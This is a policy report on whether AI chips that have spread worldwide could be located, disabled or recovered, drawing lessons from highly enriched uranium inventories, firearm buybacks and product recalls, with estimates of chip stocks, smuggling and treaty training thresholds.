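# Retrieving dual-use hardware after it has spread worldwide: lessons from uranium, weapons and product recalls for AI chips

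## What retrieval means and why AI chips raise the question

Dual-use hardware is equipment or material with both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. Highly enriched uranium (HEU), in which the isotope U-235 makes up at least 20 percent of the uranium, fuels research reactors and, if enriched enough, bombs. Most dual-use goods cross borders easily. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China*, estimated that dual-use technologies on the US control list accounted for $22.6 billion, or about 18 percent, of US exports to China in 2020, and that the government required a license for roughly 2 percent of that trade.

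Retrieval is any effort to regain control of goods that are already in other hands. Governments have attempted it with uranium and firearms, and carmakers with faulty airbags. The word covers four quite different results, which run from weakest to strongest:

1. Located. Somebody other than the holder knows where the item was on a given day. It may be elsewhere the next week.
2. Tracked. That knowledge stays current, so a move shows up. The holder can still use the item freely.
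3. Disabled. The holder keeps the item but cannot use it for the purpose that caused the worry. Depending on the method, a repair or new software may undo this.
4. Removed and destroyed. The item leaves the holder's possession and somebody makes it permanently unusable. Removal alone leaves an intact object that a later government could hand back or a thief could take.

Whatever remains outside control when the effort ends is the residual.

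Cost and the holder's resistance both rise down the list, so a planner has some reason to stop at the first step that addresses the worry. For AI chips, that step may not be very early. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, in Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a chip inside a server in Singapore, which could be running regional cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China, with the same location in both cases.

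### How an AI chip reaches its user

According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, chips are mostly smaller than a postage stamp and contain billions of components that store, move and process data. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is largely multiplying and adding long lists of numbers in parallel. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers using huge amounts of data, and inference means running the finished model. Analysts usually compare AI chips with Nvidia's H100 and add up mixed stocks in H100-equivalents.

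Many companies handle the chip on its way to a data center. A designer, usually American, sends a design file to a fabricator. For Nvidia's H200, a later chip in the H100's family, the fabricator is TSMC in Taiwan. Other firms may assemble and test the chip. A server maker such as Dell or Super Micro then builds the chips into servers, commonly eight to each. It may sell the servers to a distributor, which sells them to a reseller, which sells them to the company running the data center. That company may rent them to customers over the internet.

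So the designer's own records often stop at its first customer. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-authored a study of chip tracking at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Feldgoise said that each resale gives smugglers another opportunity for diversion, the movement of goods to a user or country other than the approved one. He added that American police have little chance to intercept the chips because factories outside the United States make most of them. He and his colleagues cite one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

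The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, knows no more than the designer about where chips end up. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips go after the first export. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Drug companies do buy such hardware, so the first sale may not have looked suspicious. The old remedy, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, was to have employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. That is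 expensive for one order and hardly possible for millions of chips.

Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put location devices in selected shipments at high risk of diversion. This method covers only chips that were already under suspicion, and it tracks them only before delivery, probably until someone unpacks the box and finds the device.

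### The first reason: enforcing export controls

The US government has the clearest motive for wanting chips back, since it forbade many of the sales. BIS published its first rules on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022. They added the chips, and computers containing them, to the control list and required licenses for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories, according to Converge Digest's *Summary of New US Multilateral Controls*. In November 2023 BIS closed a gap by requiring a license for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

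Since then, the US has tightened and loosened its limits several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with tiers of countries. In April the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to fit under the US limits for China, but it let them resume three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In May it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, and a rule effective January 15, 2026 replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse a license with case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include third-party testing in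 the United States, checks on customers and safeguards on remote access.

It is hard to say how many chips this let through. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data, which the government normally keeps confidential, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. The committee also alleged that some of Nvidia's requests relied on intermediaries that may be smuggling fronts.

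Approval has not always led to delivery, though. In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had so far been minimal. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission to import them in bulk, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia then disclosed it had sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in the quarter ending October 25 and had stopped shipping them. An eight-chip H200 server cost roughly 2 million yuan, or about $300,000, on China's unofficial market in autumn 2025. At that price $2.4 billion buys some 64,000 chips, far fewer than 600,000. Either most of the Hong Kong stock had not yet been counted as sales, or it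 is smaller than the two people thought.

Because of the reversals, an H200 that reached Shenzhen in 2024 is contraband, while an identical one that arrived under a 2026 license is lawful property. Retrieving only the contraband would require serial numbers and shipping records to tell the two apart.

Washington has so far shown little interest in recovering chips already in use. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad had applied all along, after reports that some had obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. But "until further notice," "bona fide" data center operators did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing the chips they held, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), which quotes the guidance.

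A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 goes somewhat further. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license for chips bound for any data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H100-equivalents at about 15,800 units each. The rule also covers later transfers and changes of use, even by someone who had no part in the original sale. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." The penalty for chips already abroad is therefore losing access to future chips, which should worry an operator that plans to expand but matters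 much less to one that already has enough.

### The second reason: keeping a limit on AI possible

Some researchers want to know where chips are so that governments could stop or slow AI development, a purpose that has little to do with China in particular. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that decided to do this would still be able to. Barnett wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that regards advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival. Computing power is the natural thing to restrict, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Running a finished model may take only a few, so a limit works best before dangerous models exist. Governments would also have to find the large groups of chips and gather them under monitoring, as one proposed international agreement would require.

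Barnett considers tracking new production much easier than tracking chips already sold. A handful of factories make nearly all high-end chips, whereas smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and states may stockpile chips or keep them in military sites closed to inspectors. He acknowledges that the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, sit in relatively few large data centers, mostly American. But he worries that the number of chips elsewhere could grow large enough for a secret training run even while their share of the total stays small. He admits that nobody knows how many chips would be too many.

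The two reasons for retrieving chips call for different kinds of retrieval. Export enforcement targets particular chips held by particular companies, and the United States can pursue it alone. An agreement to limit AI would cover every large cluster, including lawful ones in Virginia and Texas, and other governments would need a way to check the result.

### The case against

Chatham House, a London think tank, argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. Better algorithms need less hardware, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive models under the controls at far lower cost than its American rivals. If that is right, retrieving old chips is a waste of effort. But hardware still matters to Chinese buyers. By the end of October 2026 the unofficial price of that eight-chip H200 server had tripled in a year,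 to more than 6 million yuan. If the goal is to limit AI, better algorithms at first make retrieval more important, because each untracked chip supplies a larger share of the computing power needed for a dangerous model. Barnett reports estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and accepts that if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, controlling chips would probably be hopeless.

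Chip sellers object on commercial grounds that customers who can't buy American chips will build their own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country," as quoted by Technopolis News in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the H200 sales helped Chinese companies in the short term without slowing China's push for domestic chips. Beijing's refusal to let most of the H200s in supports this finding. The related fear that foreign buyers will distrust any chip with built-in controls is harder to dismiss. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises it about the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips.

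Sovereignty is another objection, and it seems the most serious one, at least for lawful holders. A country that bought its chips lawfully may see no reason why a foreign government should know where they are, let alone be able to switch them off. Chatham House already advises middle powers against outsourcing their security guarantees to AI systems they do not control. The strength of the objection depends on the result sought, because a state gives up much less by declaring where its chips are than by accepting a remote off switch. Barnett responds that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, though he doubts that today's leaders would agree to the same for AI.

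### How chips compare with uranium, firearms and recalled goods

Past retrievals are a guide to AI chips only where the goods are alike, and the likeness varies from trait to trait.

| | Highly enriched uranium | Firearms | Recalled consumer goods | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable item or bulk material | Both: fuel elements are items; powder, solution and scrap go by weight, with measurement error | Items, usually with a serial number | Items, usually with a serial or batch number | Items with serial numbers, often eight to a server |
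| Detectable signature | Weak radiation that shielding can hide | Metal, at short range | Usually none | None at a distance from a single chip; a large data center draws conspicuous power |
| Dependence on the maker | Low for the material itself; reactor operators need fresh fuel | Low | Moderate: parts, repairs, sometimes software updates | Moderate: software, firmware (low-level software stored on the device) and spare parts, though an installed chip can run without new ones |
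| Useful life | Practically unlimited | Decades | A few years for a phone, often more than ten for a car | Several years before newer chips make it uneconomic |
| Ease of replacement | Hard without an enrichment plant | Easy where sale is legal | Easy; the maker usually supplies the remedy | Hard for buyers under export controls; for others, a matter of money and waiting |
| Does the holder want to keep it? | Reactor operators may accept a swap; a state seeking a bomb will not | Often, though some owners will sell | Wants the product without the fault | Yes, and will pay a premium to get more |

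In principle, chips look easier to count than uranium, because nobody has to weigh them and argue about the error, and their makers have more control over them than a gunmaker has over a rifle. It also helps that chips become outdated. Uranium missed by one retrieval effort is just as dangerous at the next, while a chip hidden for ten years will be far behind whatever is then on sale, unless better algorithms have made up the difference. The comparison with recalls, in the bottom row, fails because the owner of a smuggled H200 has every reason to hide it, whereas a driver with a defective airbag wants the same thing as the manufacturer and even then may never bring the car in.

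## Setting the target: how much has to come back

Governments and companies usually report a retrieval as a percentage. This completion rate, the share of affected items that somebody actually repaired, collected or destroyed, is useful for comparing one campaign with another. It does not settle whether the danger has passed, because the danger comes from the items still out there, and their number also depends on how many there were at the start:

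residual = stock × (1 − recovery rate)

A campaign that collects 99 percent of 10,000 items leaves 100 behind. One that collects 99 percent of 20 million leaves 200,000. To judge either, a planner needs to know the smallest amount that can do the harm in question. If that is 500 items, the first campaign succeeded and the second failed by a wide margin, at the same completion rate. The same comparison gives the rate to aim for:

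required recovery rate = 1 − (smallest harmful amount ÷ stock)

For 500 items out of 20 million, it comes to 99.9975 percent.

### Harm that adds up and harm that needs a minimum

A single faulty airbag can kill a driver, so only a complete recall removes the danger. A partial recall is still worth doing because each replacement reduces the harm. A carmaker that replaces half of the faulty airbags prevents about half of the deaths they would have caused, provided the ones it replaced were as dangerous as the rest. Most firearms are similar, although the owners who hand in rifles may not be the ones most likely to fire them. For such goods, a planner can keep recovering items until the next one would cost more to recover than its removal is worth.

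With bomb material, by contrast, even a small remainder can defeat the purpose of recovery. Suppose a state holds uranium containing 5,000 kilograms of U-235 and gives up 99 percent of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms as enough for a possible bomb, so the remaining 50 kilograms could make two. The handover would cut the number of possible bombs from 200 to two, but it would fail if the aim was to keep the state from having any.

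How many AI chips a government needs to recover depends on why it wants them back. Recovering chips to enforce export controls is like recalling airbags, because the harm mostly adds up. Each smuggled H200 taken back from a Chinese company leaves it with a little less computing power, so recovering half of them is worth roughly half as much as recovering all. Recovering chips to enforce a limit on AI development is more like recovering uranium. If the remaining chips are enough to train one forbidden model, it hardly matters how many others inspectors found.

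*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues, as Barnett does, that the number of unmonitored chips matters, not their share of the total. This answers the objection that old chips aren't worth chasing because new production will soon make them a small part of the stock. The formula supports the argument, because if the world's stock of chips doubles while the harmful amount stays the same, the share that planners can safely miss halves. The paper comes from Barnett's institute, and Barnett's plan for restraining AI rests on its draft treaty.

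### The nuclear yardstick

Nuclear inspectors have had an official figure for the harmful amount of material for almost fifty years. The IAEA calls it the significant quantity and defines it as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded." It is 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 75 kilograms of U-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. Because the uranium figures count only the isotope, 25 kilograms of U-235 corresponds to 125 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent enrichment but about 28 kilograms at 90 percent. The significant quantity allows for material that a bomb maker would lose in processing, and it differs from the critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

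The agency uses the figure to plan inspections. Inspectors should be able to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity from a facility during an accounting period. They also look for what the agency calls protracted diversion, in which a holder takes small amounts until they add up to a significant quantity.

The number has drawn criticism for decades. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, writes that an advisory group proposed the values in 1977 as provisional guidelines. He considers them technically indefensible and would cut those for plutonium and HEU by a factor of about eight, bringing HEU to about 3 kilograms. He relies on estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, of how much material bomb makers of differing skill would need. For a yield of 20 kilotons, about that of the Nagasaki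 bomb, the estimates are 16 kilograms of HEU at low skill, 9 at medium and 5 at high. The Hiroshima bomb, a much cruder design, used about 64 kilograms of HEU.

So the harmful amount depends on who holds the material, and a planner has to decide how skilled to assume the holder is. In the example above, the state could keep 0.5 percent of its uranium if the threshold is 25 kilograms, but only 0.06 percent if it is 3 kilograms.

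Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against the common mistakes of reading the figure as the minimum for a bomb or as the amount in one Nagasaki-type weapon. He points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's value, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA also used 4 kilograms, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money, so any change is a political fight among member states. The official threshold reflects the cost of inspection as well as physics, and a threshold for AI chips would probably come under the same pressure.

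How quickly a holder could use the material matters too. The IAEA estimates that a state that had prepared everything else could turn HEU metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. HEU in used reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months. If some material must be left behind, it is better to leave used fuel than the same weight of HEU metal.

### From a limit on training to a number of chips

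No comparable official figure exists for AI chips, but several proposed agreements imply one. They would limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one multiplication or addition, that a developer may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

Other proposals are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the ban at 10^25 FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would set it at 10^27. All four proposals date from 2025, and their limits differ by a factor of 1,000. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the research group Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 6.6 × 10^25. The lowest limit, 10^24, would have ruled out both models, while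 the highest would have allowed a training run about 15 times the size of GPT-5's.

Scher and colleagues say they set their figure low out of caution. Nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous model, so they chose a level at which they expect models to be safe with current training methods, and left room for those methods to improve.

To turn such a limit into a number of chips, one divides it by the work a chip can do in the time available:

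chips needed = FLOP limit ÷ (peak speed of one chip × fraction of peak achieved × length of the run)

Scher and colleagues assume that the developer calculates with 8-bit numbers, a short format that makes the chip faster, and achieves half the peak speed. An H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10^15 such operations per second, so sixteen of them at half speed perform 1.58 × 10^16 per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years.

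This sum is one reason the treaty would also require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared and monitored facility, while smaller ones could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would spare almost all private owners. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, although Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to drop to 8.

Two years is less reassuring for models that already exist. The draft treaty caps further training of these models at 10^23 FLOP, because developers have released the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of many of them, and nobody can retrieve released weights. On the same assumptions, 16 unmonitored H100s would reach that cap in 73 days.

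A planner may also worry about a developer who has more chips and wants to finish sooner. The table uses the same assumptions for a 30-day run and a year-long run, and compares the results with a world stock of about 20 million AI chips.

| Training limit | Proposed by | H100s for a 30-day run | Share of world stock | H100s for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 390 | 0.002% | 32 |
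| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,900 | 0.02% | 320 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 390,000 | 1.9% | 32,000 |

To prevent a 30-day run at the lowest limit, a retrieval would have to account for 99.998 percent of all chips. It could miss only 390 chips, enough to fill 49 ordinary eight-chip servers and far fewer than the roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents that make a data center reasonably easy to spot from above. At the highest limit, it would have to account for 98.1 percent, which is still demanding because smugglers may have taken more than 390,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025 alone.

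### What the estimate assumes

The shares in the table assume the worst case, in which one actor controls every chip left over. This is often unrealistic when many chips remain. If 390,000 missed H100s belonged to 1,000 unrelated holders with 390 each, each holder would need about 80 years to train a 10^27 model but could complete a 10^24 run in a month. The total residual therefore matters less than the largest amount that one actor could assemble. A planner with a high limit can tolerate a larger residual if it is widely scattered, but scattering helps much less when the limit is low.

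The table also counts every chip as one H100, but newer chips are faster and older ones slower. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems counts for about 2.3 H100s, so about 170 of them would do the work of 390 H100s. The A100, the generation before the H100, runs at about a third of an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. Smugglers' customers presumably prefer newer chips, and if most of the missing chips are new, counting chips understates the problem. Both the stock and the residual should therefore be measured in H100-equivalents.

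The other assumptions rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two or so, whereas the choice between 10^24 and 10^27 changes it by a factor of 1,000. A developer who used 16-bit numbers would need twice as many H100s, and one who got more than half the peak speed would need fewer.

### Better algorithms shrink the harmful amount

A FLOP limit is a stand-in for a limit on how capable a model can be. Barnett reports that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, a planner has to divide the amount of computation considered harmful by that factor every year.

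At the 3-fold rate, the 390,000 H100s in the table become 130,000 after one year and about 14,000 after three, so the tolerable share falls from 1.9 percent to 0.07 percent. At the 60-fold rate, they become 6,500 after one year and about 110 after two. The lower limit of 390 H100s falls below the treaty's 16-chip threshold in just under three years at the 3-fold rate. From then on, a cluster too small for the treaty to cover could do in a month what the treaty was meant to ban.

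Better algorithms can therefore outweigh the aging of chips. A hidden H100 can train a stronger model each year until it breaks, so the stock of unrecovered chips can become more dangerous even if nobody adds to it.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold on its own, which is nearly two years of progress at the 3-fold rate. They would therefore restrict research on AI algorithms as well as chips, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Even a partly effective restriction would gain time. If progress slowed to 50 percent a year, the number of H100s would take about eight years to fall from 390 to 16.

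As the number of chips needed to cause harm falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of known chips and tracking of new ones to keep working fairly well, because each chip is already on record. They expect finding hidden chips to become much harder, because a smaller site looks more like any other building and more people can afford one.

The number of chips needed to cause harm is smallest if somebody has already trained a dangerous model, because running it may take only a few. If eight chips out of 20 million are enough, the required recovery rate is 99.99996 percent, which no planner could promise. Recovering the model is no easier, because the weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, and Barnett notes that nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone.

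### Chips that work together from different places

The 16-chip limit is based on the idea that small, scattered lots of chips are harmless. Training a large model normally requires chips to exchange data constantly over very fast links, so developers put them in one building. In distributed training, chips at separate sites instead work independently for a while, then exchange compressed updates over the internet.

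Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modeled a developer who keeps every site within 16 H100-equivalents and has up to two years to train a model. The hardware needed to pass 10^24 FLOP cost less than $2 million. That rose to about $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26, because more work is wasted as more sites take part. At 10^25, spreading the chips across sites linked by an ordinary connection cost about three times as much as keeping them together.

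These figures are partly extrapolation. The largest published run of the kind Rahman modeled used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the lowest ban threshold, and the estimates become less reliable as the scale grows. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough training data and stays hidden, though he finds that six months would also be enough to pass the limits. The estimate for 10^24 is the most reliable because it goes only slightly beyond what researchers have already done. It also concerns the limit that the 16-chip rule exists to protect.

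Scher and colleagues' draft rules count chips networked to work together as one cluster, so a training run spread across several sites would break them, but inspectors would have trouble detecting it. A planner should therefore add up all the chips one actor controls across every site, then allow for the computing work lost to distribution. If half is lost, a 30-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs 780 H100s instead of 390. The extra hardware gives inspectors a little more to find, which is why Rahman rates a chip registry among the best countermeasures, along with whistleblower programs and memory limits on unregistered clusters. He expects monitoring internet traffic to help little, because a developer could easily disguise the communication between sites.

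## Counting what was sold and who holds it

A required recovery rate means little until somebody knows the size of the stock, so the first practical step is an inventory. The obvious way to make one is to add up everything in the seller's sales records, subtract what came back or no longer exists, and ask each holder to confirm the rest. The addition is usually easy, but the other two steps often fail because sellers have little reason to record what buyers do after the sale.

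### Uranium exported since the 1950s

The United States has supplied highly enriched uranium (HEU) to foreign reactors since the 1950s, under agreements in which the partner promises to guard it and use it peacefully. In 1992 Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses such exports, 90 days to report the location, condition and use of past shipments.

In January 1993 the NRC reported that it could not reconcile American records with those of every foreign holder in the time allowed. GAO reviewed the paperwork behind that report and found that the NRC had verified the location of 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms of uranium, or 6.6 percent (*Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 2011). GAO describes the 17,500 kilograms once as the total ever exported and once as the amount still abroad in 1993. If it is the total ever exported, some of the unverified uranium had already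 been returned, and the NRC had verified somewhat more than 6.6 percent of what was still abroad.

The result looks better still when counted by holder. The NRC's estimate matched the partner's own figure for 22 partners and differed for 6, and another 8 replied too late. If the verified 1,160 kilograms is what the 22 matching partners held, they averaged about 53 kilograms each, and the other 14 averaged more than 1,100. The NRC had apparently confirmed the small holders and missed the large ones. Since it had 90 days, it would have done better to start with the largest.

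The NRC wrote that it was working on the mismatches, but GAO found no sign that anyone had resolved them. The Energy Department completed the first inventory of US-origin HEU abroad in June 2013, 21 years after Congress had asked for one. It found more than 13,000 kilograms, according to GAO's follow-up report, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015). It finished the work less than two years after GAO had recommended the inventory and the department had called it unnecessary, so the long delay seems to have been due more to priorities than to difficulty.

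### Why the records ran out

The Energy Department and the NRC keep a joint database of nuclear exports. Its managers told GAO that it was accurate about what had left the country, but that nobody should use it to estimate what was still abroad. It did not record whether fuel had gone into a reactor, how much of the fuel the reactor had used, or which building the fuel was in. If a partner passed material to another country, the database included the transfer only when the partner reported it. GAO had already described the tracking system as incomplete and inaccurate in 1982.

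Nearly all US nuclear cooperation agreements oblige the partner to supply an inventory on request, but American officials regularly requested one from only five partners, and only one of the five exchanged figures for each facility. The annual report on Japan was 69 pages long, while the one on Euratom, the European nuclear community, covered 27 countries in a single page.

Officials did not ask for more because the agreements are reciprocal, so a partner that listed its facilities could demand the same in return. The United States would have had to report on hundreds of sites that held Australian uranium, compared with a few sites for Australia. Yet Australia, which exports about 13 percent of the world's uranium, compares records with all its partners each year and tells its parliament where the material is.

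IAEA inspections could not fill the gap because inspectors check how much material a country holds without sorting it by country of origin, and the agency keeps its findings confidential. American teams could visit only with the partner country's permission. They made 55 visits from 1994 through 2010 and found that security met international guidelines about half the time. In 2015 GAO identified 11 sites, holding more than 3,500 kilograms of US-origin HEU, that no American team had visited in over 20 years. At 90 percent enrichment, that would be about 125 significant quantities.

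### Unverified does not mean missing

The 1993 figures are not evidence that 16,340 kilograms of bomb material were lost or stolen. Eight partners were late with their paperwork. Reactors also use up U-235, so fuel shipped decades earlier contained less of it by 1993 and may no longer have been enriched enough to count as HEU.

Some of the uranium was also no longer HEU because it had been diluted. Energy Department officials told GAO that the Dounreay site in Scotland had blended 1,240 kilograms of US-origin material with less enriched uranium, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. One large batch was blended in 1985, eight years before the NRC reported, but a ledger of exports would still have listed it as HEU. In 2011, officials believed that more than 10,000 kilograms of the rest were in reactor fuel in Germany, France and Japan, under adequate protection.

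The United States would probably not have noticed if some of the uranium had gone missing, because a late reply from an ally and a theft would leave the same gap in its records. A planner can use an unverified balance to decide where to look first, but should not report that material as either lost or safe.

### The world's AI chips and their owners

Outsiders know more about the overall stock of AI chips than the NRC knew about uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. Chinese owners held 1.12 million of the rest, and smaller known companies and unidentified owners held the other 3.36 million.

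Koopmanschap and Barten give these figures in chips, but they are almost certainly counting H100-equivalents as of the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. It also puts nearly 300,000 at a quarter of what China had bought lawfully or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million. Both totals are close to the figures above. The stock has grown a good deal since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

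Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type were sold instead of counting them individually. Its *Methodology* explains that it divides the revenue chip designers publish by estimated prices. It then assigns the chips to owners, using Nvidia's statement that about half of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies and financial analysts' estimates of how much each one buys. For 2024, the estimates give Microsoft about 21 percent, Meta 11 percent, and Amazon and Google 8 percent each. Epoch AI checks these shares against the capital spending that the companies report.

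Some owners publish enough for a more direct count. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in a securities filing that it had 250,000 at the end of 2024. Epoch AI used the company's later reports on electrical capacity to estimate how many more it added in 2025, and calculated that it should have earned about $4.9 billion that year with that many chips. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion, so the method seems to work well for a company that publishes its accounts.

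Counting works much less well further down the chain. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its first customer, often a server maker, and roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power has no breakdown by owner. Epoch AI thinks dozens of small cloud companies hold much of it. Even the 15.7 million with a named owner are an estimate of how much each company has. The estimate has no serial numbers, so an inspector could not use it to check a particular rack.

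Ownership is very concentrated, which makes the chips easier to count. Five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Google alone holds about 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, and about three-quarters of that is in TPUs, which Google designed and mostly kept. A government that obtained complete lists from these five companies would have accounted for most of the stock.

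That would be good enough for export enforcement but not for a strict limit on training. The 3.36 million in the "other" category is about 8,600 times the 390 H100s that could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Most owners in that category are presumably ordinary businesses, but a planner would have to check them all.

Epoch AI used customs records, a partly separate source, to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes. Chinese owners had only 5.5 percent of the 20.2 million. Smuggling may explain part of this gap, because Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for Chinese owners, but the dates also differ and a company can own chips abroad.

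### How many chips smugglers took

On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) summarizes Huang's defense as not having known, and reports that a Republican senator wants to see the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned the company. Those letters would test his defense. If Huang is right, Nvidia's own records cannot show where the smuggled chips went.

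Two cases account for most of the publicly alleged smuggling. In the larger one, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with diverting Nvidia servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* says they allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. The servers were worth $2.5 billion and, by Epoch AI's estimate, held about 80,000 chips. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, though it also alleges that most of the servers ordered went there.

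The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000. The NRC attempted the same comparison with uranium, checking the seller's records against what the holder could show. In both cases, a shortfall doesn't show where the missing items are. The other 50,000 chips may be in China or in a warehouse that nobody checked, so Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them was smuggled.

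Together the two cases make up about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. To estimate total smuggling from this list, Epoch AI uses a central guess that journalists and investigators detect a quarter of it, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It treats rates as low as 10 percent as plausible. After discounting allegations that may be false or exaggerated, it estimates that about 530,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025.

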